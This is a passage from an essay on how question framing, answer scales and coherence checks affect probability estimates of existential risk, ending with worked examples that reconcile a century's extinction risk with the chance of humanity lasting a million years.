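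Most people in the second group actually answered close to 58%. A minority gave very low ratings, and in most of the original experiments this minority accounted for much of the effect. When Ingendahl and colleagues asked people to explain their ratings, some had averaged the seven numbers, which gives about 8%. Those who mentioned the 58% in their explanations showed no effect. Since people may invent explanations afterwards, the researchers also tested whether helping people understand the numbers would change their ratings. The table gives the gap between the groups in standard deviations:

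| Scenario | Stated risk | Gap without help | Gap with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flea bites | 58%, from seven fleas | 0.70 | 0.23 with a pie chart; none after a practice sum |
| Lack of vitamin B12 | 96%, through 21 proteins | 1.39 | 0.87 with a pie chart |
| Pollen | 86%, from two pollens | 0.85 | 0.37 after a practice sum |

The help worked least well with 21 proteins, where nobody had told the participants the total and most didn't know it. Misunderstanding therefore explains much, but perhaps not all, of the effect. Karmarkar and Kupor's own explanation was that small numbers make people think about how unlikely the outcome is.

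The two effects are compatible because they arise in different tasks. Support theory concerns people who have to come up with the probability themselves, and for them a list of causes is a reminder. In the flea scenario, the researchers supply every number, so the list adds nothing except a series of small figures that people may combine wrongly. (Ingendahl and colleagues add that support theory itself predicts lower judgements in some cases, for example when people mentally regroup very similar causes as one.)

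Experts who consider 20 dangers one by one may therefore arrive at a higher total risk of extinction than if they had estimated it directly. But readers who see that list as 20 risks of 0.25% each may worry less than readers who see a single risk of 5%. Dividing a risk by decade instead of by cause also produces small numbers, but is less likely to remind anyone of a new danger. The flea, vitamin and pollen experiments all divided risks by cause, so they don't test the effect of dividing by decade.

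### Percentages, odds and examples of rare events

The scale on which people answer can affect their estimates far more than how they split the question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, and subject experts put it at 6%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did little to change either side's views.

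The researchers also surveyed 912 American college graduates, whose median estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 was 5%. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), the institute's research director describes a follow-up with the same group. The researchers gave them examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. For extinction caused by AI, it fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

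The follow-up changed two things at once, the format of the answer and the examples beside it. The ten examples ranged from a coin landing tails (1 in 2) to a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median answer was close to the last of these. In later work, the researchers removed the lowest examples, and several people chose the lowest one that remained, so the examples themselves influenced at least those people's answers.

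Karger reports no test of the format alone. The format might matter because people mostly see odds used for rare events, such as winning a lottery, and percentages used for events that could go either way, such as elections. A commenter on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* proposed testing this by showing one group examples of rare events as percentages and another group examples of common events as odds. The examples would be the main cause if the first group still gave tiny answers, and the format would be the main cause if the second group did.

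Neither answer is a good measure of what the public believes. Karger suggests that people who pick the lowest example may only mean that they consider the risk very low. The median answer for all causes together, 1 in 15 million, is also hard to defend as an estimate. On Hellman's figure, the risk from asteroids alone is about 1 in 1.3 million by 2100, more than ten times as high.

Applying these answers to a longer span makes the gap between them absurd. Humanity has less than a 1-in-10²⁸⁵ chance of lasting a million years if the risk is fixed at 5% every 78 years, but a 99.9% chance if it is 1 in 15 million over the same period. The same people gave both answers, and most of them had probably never thought about the difference between one in a thousand and one in a million.

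Experts and superforecasters may be less sensitive to the wording, because they have more practice with probabilities and often have settled views on the subject. When Karger gave the interview, nobody had asked them the second version of the question. Even if the effect were a thousand times weaker for them, it would still change an estimate by a factor of 750.

Researchers can at least test which ways of asking produce accurate answers for rare events with known frequencies. Karger described a large experiment of this kind, led by Pavel Atanasov. Karger said that some methods seemed more accurate than others, but that the team had collected only a few hundred people's forecasts. The institute doesn't appear to have published the results.

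He demonstrated the idea on his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, by asking for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She first guessed less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the correct answer of about 1 in 50,000. The lightning figure helped because lightning and stings kill at similar rates and she could reason about which was more common. Nobody knows which risks are similarly close to the risk of extinction, so a list of example risks could just as easily mislead.

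A comment on *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts* suggests giving people no examples. They would first choose an order of magnitude, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it down. They would also check what their answers imply when taken together. For instance, someone who puts the risk from all biological threats at 1% and from natural pandemics at 0.8% is attributing 80% of the biological risk to nature, and may want to reconsider. But any list of magnitudes has a lowest option, which could attract people just as the lowest example did.

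### Whether forecasts for different dates fit together

Researchers can also test coherence by asking about several dates. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a survey in which experts estimated, for some questions, the probability of an event within 10, 25 or 50 years and, for others, the year by which its probability would reach 10%, 50% or 90%. The two sets of answers should agree because they describe the same curve of probability over time, but they differed for every event in the survey, and the researchers averaged them.

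Tetlock and colleagues checked whether the forecasts in their study for nuclear proliferation and border changes rose over time as they would if the risk stayed constant. At a constant risk, a 20% chance within five years becomes 36% within ten and 67% within 25. They used each person's five-year forecast to calculate what the later ones should be, and the person's actual forecasts differed from the calculated ones by 8 percentage points on average. Adding up the risk instead of compounding it fitted worse, with an average difference of 10 points. Both fits look better because many forecasts were zero.

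For most people who started at 10% or more, forecasts rose more slowly over longer periods than a fixed risk implies. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that they stayed too close to their first answer. But a slower rise is correct for someone who is unsure of the risk, so some of the apparent error may be sound reasoning. Under a Beta(1, 4) model, for example, a 20% chance within five years becomes 33% within ten years and 56% within 25.

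In 1997, 34 of the forecasters also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The table compares the average answers of the 11 specialists on proliferation and the 23 others with the figures that their ten-year answers would imply at a fixed risk:

| Years ahead | Specialists | Fixed risk from their ten-year answer | Others | Fixed risk from their ten-year answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
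| 10 | 5% | 5% | 13% | 13% |
| 25 | 11% | 12% | 18% | 29% |
| 50 | 29% | 23% | 30% | 50% |
| 100 | 40% | 40% | 42% | 75% |

The two groups almost agreed about the century but disagreed sharply about its first decade. Multiplying out the ten-year answers would have suggested that the others were far more pessimistic about the century than the specialists. The groups are small, and even if every member assumes a fixed risk, the group's average can rise more slowly than a fixed risk would predict, because members assume different risks. The specialists' answers may also fit a fixed risk closely partly by luck, since the answer scale was so coarse.

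In a later Forecasting Research Institute project, answers changed even more with the time span. The project brought together 22 people, some very concerned about AI risk and others sceptical. As Karger told Rodriguez and Harris, the concerned group put the existential risk from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Over 1,000 years, the concerned group put the chance of a wider set of AI disasters at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. If the risks by 2100 continued at a fixed rate for 1,000 years, they would reach about 97% for the concerned group and 1.3% for the sceptics.

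The wider set of disasters could explain part of the rise in the sceptics' figure, but not why the concerned group's figure is so far below 97%, because including more disasters should have raised it. The concerned group must expect most of the danger to come this century, as in the time of perils, while the sceptics expect most of it later. A forecast for one century is therefore a poor guide to what either group expects in the long run.

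People who bet money on dates have a stronger reason to be consistent. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) studied the prediction market Polymarket, which often lists the same question with several deadlines. An event that happens by March has also happened by December, so the December contract should never be cheaper. Across 282 sets of contracts on geopolitical events, a later deadline was priced more than two cents on the dollar below an earlier one in only 0.6% of daily observations. When the later contract is cheaper, a trader can make a safe profit by buying it and betting against the earlier one.

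Correct order is a weak form of coherence, but the prices also show how traders expect risk to change. On 21 February 2026, they implied a 20% chance that the United States would strike Iran by the end of February, 63% by the end of March and 75% by the end of the year. If there was no strike by the end of March, the implied chance of one in the following nine months was about 32%. Applying the first week's 20% to every remaining week of the year would have put the chance of a strike by the end of the year above 99.99%. The strike came on 28 February. Fan and colleagues also found that warnings of an event within seven days were more often right when they were based on contracts for all the deadlines instead of a single contract.

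Markets seem to price bets less accurately when several events must all happen. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) finds that such sports bets are systematically overpriced, by an amount that depends on the number of events. This resembles Bar-Hillel's finding that people overestimate the probability of a series of successes, but sellers charging larger margins on complicated bets could produce the same pattern.

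Language models have no money at stake and often answer each question separately. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for the probabilities of various stock returns and calculated how much a bettor could be sure of winning from the inconsistencies. One model gave two neighbouring ranges of returns probabilities of 40.00% and 38.33%, which add up to 78.33%, but gave the combined range 81.67%. If a model's answers are adjusted to be coherent, with the largest adjustment kept as small as possible, that largest adjustment equals the guaranteed profit per dollar staked. It averaged about 0.2 percentage points for the best model and 20 for the worst.

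Andrews and Sarkar also asked one model about returns on up to four successive days. Its answers became less coherent when the questions linked the days, for example by asking for the chance that a stock would rise on both of two days. A long survival claim links far more than four periods. More coherent models also tended to be more accurate, but coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a forecaster who is certain of a single absurd outcome can be perfectly coherent.

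### The missing test over many periods

Comparing the accuracy of split and direct estimates is harder when an event can happen at any time. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) demonstrates the problem by simulating 100,000 events and a forecaster who knows the exact probability of each. Even this forecaster looks badly calibrated if researchers score the forecasts before all the deadlines have passed.

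Suppose 100 events each have a 50% chance of happening within ten years, at a constant risk. After five years, about 29 have happened, and the questions about the other 71 remain open. A researcher who scores only the settled questions will find that every event forecast at 50% happened. Asking for a probability at each of many dates avoids this problem, because researchers can score the forecasts for dates that have passed.

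The Forecasting Research Institute has begun to score its 2022 tournament. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, on which superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. That result gives no reason to prefer either group's estimate of extinction risk. Because the comparison was between groups of people, it also doesn't show whether the way a question is asked affects accuracy.

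No published study appears to have compared the accuracy of split and direct estimates over hundreds of periods, where the two methods differ most. The students' general knowledge questions didn't involve long spans of time, the language models forecast a few weeks ahead, and Tetlock's forecasters gave answers for a handful of dates without estimating the risk in each year between them.

Researchers could get evidence on this without waiting centuries by using companies founded in 1900. They could ask each participant for the chance that a typical one survived 100 years and, separately, for its yearly risk of closing at various ages. Historical records would show whether the direct answer or the product of the yearly survival chances was closer, and whether people go wrong because they ignore how the risk changes with age or because they misjudge it from the start. However, 100 years is far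 shorter than ten million centuries, and people can learn from thousands of similar companies but have no such comparison group for humanity.

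## Bringing the two numbers into agreement: a worked example

Nobody can wait to see whether direct or multiplied estimates of long-run survival are more accurate, so someone whose two answers conflict has to examine the reasons behind them. Suppose a person judges the whole span at once and gives humanity a 30% chance of surviving another million years, but also puts the risk of extinction this century at 1%. If the risk stayed at 1% in every century, the chance of surviving all 10,000 centuries would be 0.99^10,000, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. A 30% chance of survival implies a constant risk of about 1 in 8,300 per century, which is 83 times lower than 1%.

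The two numbers are inconsistent only if the person also believes that every later century will be as dangerous as this one. People seldom state that belief, but they adopt it without noticing when they put this century's figure into the fixed-risk formula, so it is the first thing to question.

### Three hypotheses about the risk

The person can replace that belief with a list of ways the risk might develop. Suppose they settle on three:

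| Hypothesis | Credence | Risk this century | Chance of lasting a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the risk stays at 1% a century | 60% | 1% | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| B: it is 1% for five centuries, then 1 in 100,000 | 30% | 1% | 86% |
| C: it is 1 in 10,000 throughout | 10% | 0.01% | 37% |
| Average, weighted by credence | | 0.9% | 29.5% |

Both of the original numbers come through almost unchanged. They fit together because, as with any mixture of risks, survival is evidence for the safer hypotheses:

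| Centuries survived | Credence in A | Credence in B | Credence in C | Risk in the next century | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.9% | 100% |
| 100 | 36% | 47% | 16% | 0.37% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 0.007% | 76% | 24% | 0.003% | 37% |
| 5,000 | practically 0 | 82% | 18% | 0.003% | 33% |

This shows that the person can hold both numbers, but not that they should, because anyone can choose credences that add up to the answer they started with. Hypothesis B accounts for about 26 of the 29.5 percentage points, so the 30% depends mostly on how strong the reasons for B are. If the person cuts B to 3% and moves the rest of B's credence to A, the chance of lasting a million years falls to about 6%. The risk for this century stays at 0.9%, because it is the same under A and B.

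Other changes to the example also affect the two results very differently:

| Change to the example | Risk this century | Chance of lasting a million years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9% | 29.5% |
| Present risk in A and B is 0.1%, not 1% | 0.09% | 31% |
| Dangerous period in B lasts 50 centuries, not five | 0.9% | 20% |
| Later risk in B is 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 14% |
| Credence in B is 3%, with the rest given to A | 0.9% | 6% |
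| Later risk in B is 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 4% |

Making the present risk ten times lower hardly changes the chance of surviving a million years. The person needs evidence that the risk will fall a thousandfold within about five centuries and then stay that low. Shulman expects this to happen, but Thorstad doubts it.

### Five checks, in order

The same steps work for any pair of survival estimates that seem to conflict. The first two steps need only arithmetic and may explain the conflict before anyone has to weigh evidence.

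The first step is to convert each number into the other's terms. If the risk is fixed, the risk per period is approximately the natural logarithm of the survival chance, without its minus sign, divided by the number of periods. Here that is 1.2 divided by 10,000, or about 1 in 8,300. The next step is to consider whether either converted number is believable. Someone who finds a survival chance of 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ absurdly low for the million years, and a risk of 1 in 8,300 too low for this century, doesn't believe the risk is fixed.

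The second step is to recompute with years instead of centuries. A risk of 1% a century is about 1 in 10,000 a year, and multiplying the yearly survival probabilities over a million years gives the same 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if the person estimates the yearly risk afresh, they may say 1 in 1,000 because it seems suitably small, which amounts to 9.5% a century. The chain rule can't create this gap, so the person has made two different judgements and should work out which one they had reasons for.

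The third check is for a number chosen only because it sounds moderate. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, explain how people may arrive at such numbers. When an analyst divides the possibilities into events, people seem to start by giving each event the same probability, then adjust too little for what they know. Fox and Clemen found this bias in five studies, for separate events and for continuous quantities. It was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but top experts in decision analysis still showed it.

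Wording alone can change how people divide the possibilities. Asking whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week suggests two outcomes, while asking which day will be hottest suggests seven. In a 2003 experiment by Fox and Rottenstreich, people read part of a reference for a job applicant and estimated her chance of an offer. The median estimate was 40% when the wording suggested two outcomes and 23% when it suggested several. In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated four of the 2003 studies with 603 Americans. They mostly found the effect again, but it was weaker. They found no consistent support for it in a question about share prices or in a choice between a bet and a sure $10.

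Someone could have arrived at 30% by starting with two equally likely outcomes, that humanity lasts a million years or that it doesn't, and then lowering the 50% a little for the known dangers. If the question had listed ten blocks of 100,000 years in which humanity might end, plus "later", splitting the probability equally among the eleven options would have put only about 9% on "later".

The list of hypotheses can have the same effect. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, a paper on reducing this bias, models a judged probability as a mixture of the person's real assessment and an equal split across the hypotheses. Suppose a person's considered credences are 87% for A, 3% for B and 10% for C, but their answers drift a fifth of the way towards equal thirds. The implied chance of surviving a million years rises from 6% to 13%. If an analyst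 then splits B into two versions, one where treaties lower the risk and one where new technology does, the same drift towards equal quarters gives 15%. It is worth trying several lists to see whether the total credence in a lasting fall in risk changes.

Giving a range instead of a single number doesn't remove the problem. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two studies in which people's lower and upper probabilities also depended on how the question divided the possibilities. Earlier answers can also act as anchors for later ones, and Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016) build a correction for this in questionnaires in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*. Someone who wants two separate estimates should leave time between the question about the century and the question about the million years.

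The fourth step is to ask how surviving the first half of the million years would change the estimate for the second. With a fixed risk, a 30% chance of surviving the whole span means a 55% chance of surviving each half. Under the three hypotheses, humanity has a 33% chance of surviving the first half and, if it does, an 89% chance of surviving the second. Someone who gives the same odds for both halves is treating the risk as known and constant, and can't consistently combine the 30% estimate with a 1% risk this century.

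This check is easy to get wrong. Fox and Levav asked people for the chance that Ames is the strongest of three candidates, given that Ames is stronger than Clark. If every ranking was equally likely at first, the answer is two thirds, because Ames comes first in two of the three rankings that put Ames above Clark. Fox and Levav argue that people answer such questions by listing the possibilities, striking out those that the new fact excludes and counting the rest. Here, striking out Clark leaves two candidates, which suggests one half.

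The same shortcut would make the survival estimate wrong. Someone might rule out the futures in which humanity has already gone extinct but leave the credences in A, B and C at 60%, 30% and 10%. After 1,000 centuries, they would put the risk for the next century at 0.6%, nearly 200 times too high.

The fifth step is to revise the number with less support. The statistician Leonard Savage wrote in 1954 that when opinions conflict, "we sacrifice the unsure opinion to the sure ones", and complained that no theory explained what "sure" meant. Brown and Lindley (1978), in *Reconciling Incoherent Judgments (RIJ)*, reject a common answer, that the more elaborate calculation is the surer one. A calculation that requires unfamiliar judgements may deserve less trust than a direct estimate.

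In the example, the person can defend the 1% by pointing to specific current dangers. If they can't give comparable reasons for putting 30% on B, they should lower B, which will also lower their 30% estimate of surviving the million years. Unless they have learned something about this century, they shouldn't keep that 30% by lowering their estimate of this century's risk to 1 in 8,300.

### Averaging the two answers

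Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978), in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, try to make Savage's advice precise. They compare a person's probabilities to a surveyor's measurements of angles and distances, which never quite fit the laws of geometry. The surveyor adjusts the measurements until they fit, changing the most precise ones least. To measure a probability's precision, Lindley and colleagues ask the person for a range of values. Someone who says 50% for a tossed coin will give a narrow range around it, but may give a wide range around 50% for a tossed drawing pin.

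One of their examples has the same form as a survival claim over two periods. A man puts his chance of getting cancer at 40%, and his chance of dying from it if he gets it at 70%. The product is 28%, but asked directly, he gives a 35% chance of dying from cancer. If all three answers have independent errors with the same variance, the variance of the product is about 0.7² + 0.4² = 0.65 times that of the direct answer. Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its variance gives:

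(0.35 + 0.28/0.65) / (1 + 1/0.65) ≈ 0.31

The combined figure is about two and a half times as precise as the direct answer alone, but shared errors reduce that gain. In another of their examples, about an energy crisis, moderate correlations left the combined probability at 67% but cut its precision from three times the direct answer's to one and a half times.

For the million years, the same method gives very different answers depending on the scale. On the ordinary probability scale, the usual approximation gives 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ almost no error, because a slight change in the risk per century barely changes a number so close to zero. The weighted average is then practically zero.

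Lindley and colleagues suggest that log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), may suit small probabilities better. Suppose the direct estimate is typically off by one unit on that scale, so the 30% could easily have been 14% or 54%. If the risk per century is typically off by half a percentage point, the product is off by about 50 units. The product therefore gets about 1/2,500 of the weight, and the combined answer is 29%.

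The two numbers rest on different beliefs about the future, so averaging them makes less sense than averaging two rough measurements of the same quantity. Brown and Lindley describe a similar conflict in the judgements of an official who was helping to regulate nuclear waste. He considered one death as bad as 20 cases of sterility, and one child born with a disability as bad as two deaths. Those answers imply that one such birth is as bad as 40 cases of sterility, but when asked to compare the two directly, he said it was as bad as 1.1 cases.

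He could not have learned what he valued by averaging 40 and 1.1. He had been thinking about population growth in the first comparison and about personal anguish in the last. Once he considered both throughout, he resolved the conflict fairly easily. The person with the survival estimates may likewise have been thinking of present dangers when they said 1% and of a stable future civilisation when they said 30%. Listing hypotheses makes them consider both for each estimate.

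### How much repair, and where

Philosophers have approached the problem by measuring how far a set of credences is from coherence. De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, add up the changes needed to reach the nearest coherent set. That total equals the most a bettor could be certain of winning from someone with the original credences, if no bet has a stake above $1.

Suppose someone gives these four credences:

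| Claim | Credence | Smallest total change (one version) | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity lasts a million years | 30% | 39% | 33.6% |
| It survives this century but dies out before then | 60% | 60% | 63.6% |
| It survives this century | 99% | 99% | 97.2% |
| It dies out this century | 1% | 1% | 2.8% |

The first two credences should add up to the third, but they fall nine percentage points short, so a bettor could guarantee a profit of nine cents. The person can fix this by adding nine points to the first, adding them to the second, or dividing them between the two in any proportion. These repairs are all equally small on De Bona and Staffel's measure.

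Least squares selects the single repair that minimises the sum of the squared changes. Lindley and colleagues use it when all the answers are equally precise. But here it nearly triples the risk of extinction this century, because it treats a rise from 1% to 2.8% as a change of only 1.8 percentage points. Someone who was sure of the 1% would have to give it more weight or measure the changes in log-odds.

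The smallest repair also depends on which credences the person lists. Suppose they list the chance of surviving to the end of each of the first 9,999 centuries, assuming a fixed risk of 1% per century, then add their 30% for surviving all 10,000. The smallest repair keeps the long list and cuts the 30% to practically zero. The thousands of numbers outweigh the one, although they all came from a single assumption. Lindley and colleagues' method can allow for this if the person says that the errors in the listed numbers are shared. But judgements about errors can also conflict, and they concede that the process has to assume coherence somewhere to avoid an infinite regress.

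Staffel (2018), in *Unsettled Thoughts*, extends the accuracy argument for coherence to partial repairs. She argues that less incoherent credences are generally more accurate and better at guiding action. Konek, in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, thinks her argument needs a small change. With or without that change, it concerns the credences taken together. The least-squares repair above lowers their total squared error whatever happens, but if humanity survives this century, 2.8% will have been a worse estimate of this century's risk than 1%.

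People can answer a new question without first fixing every inconsistency in their credences. De Bona and Staffel propose that when a person adds a credence, it shouldn't make the whole set more incoherent. By that standard, someone with the four credences above could give any answer from 61% to 70% for the chance that humanity dies out within a million years, but an answer of 50% would make the set more incoherent.

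### Many coherent sets fit the same two numbers

Even a perfectly coherent person has a great deal left to decide. The three hypotheses gave a 0.9% risk this century and about a 30% chance of lasting a million years, but quite different beliefs give the same two figures:

| Beliefs about the risk per century | Risk this century | Chance of lasting 1,000 centuries | Chance of lasting a million years | Chance of lasting a billion years |
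|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C with the original credences | 0.9% | 37% | 29.5% | practically 0 |
| 70% credence in 1.3% throughout, 30% in 1 in a million throughout | 0.9% | 30% | 30% | 1 in 73,000 |
| Certainty that it is 0.9% this century, then 1 in 8,250 | 0.9% | 88% | 29.5% | practically 0 |

People who hold these three sets of beliefs would disagree about the next 100,000 years, and they would need different evidence. The first needs reasons to expect a thousandfold fall in risk within a few centuries. The second expects the risk to stay the same, but needs reasons to think today's dangers may be thousands of times smaller than they appear. The third needs reasons to be certain that the risk will fall to about a seventieth of its present level by the end of this century.
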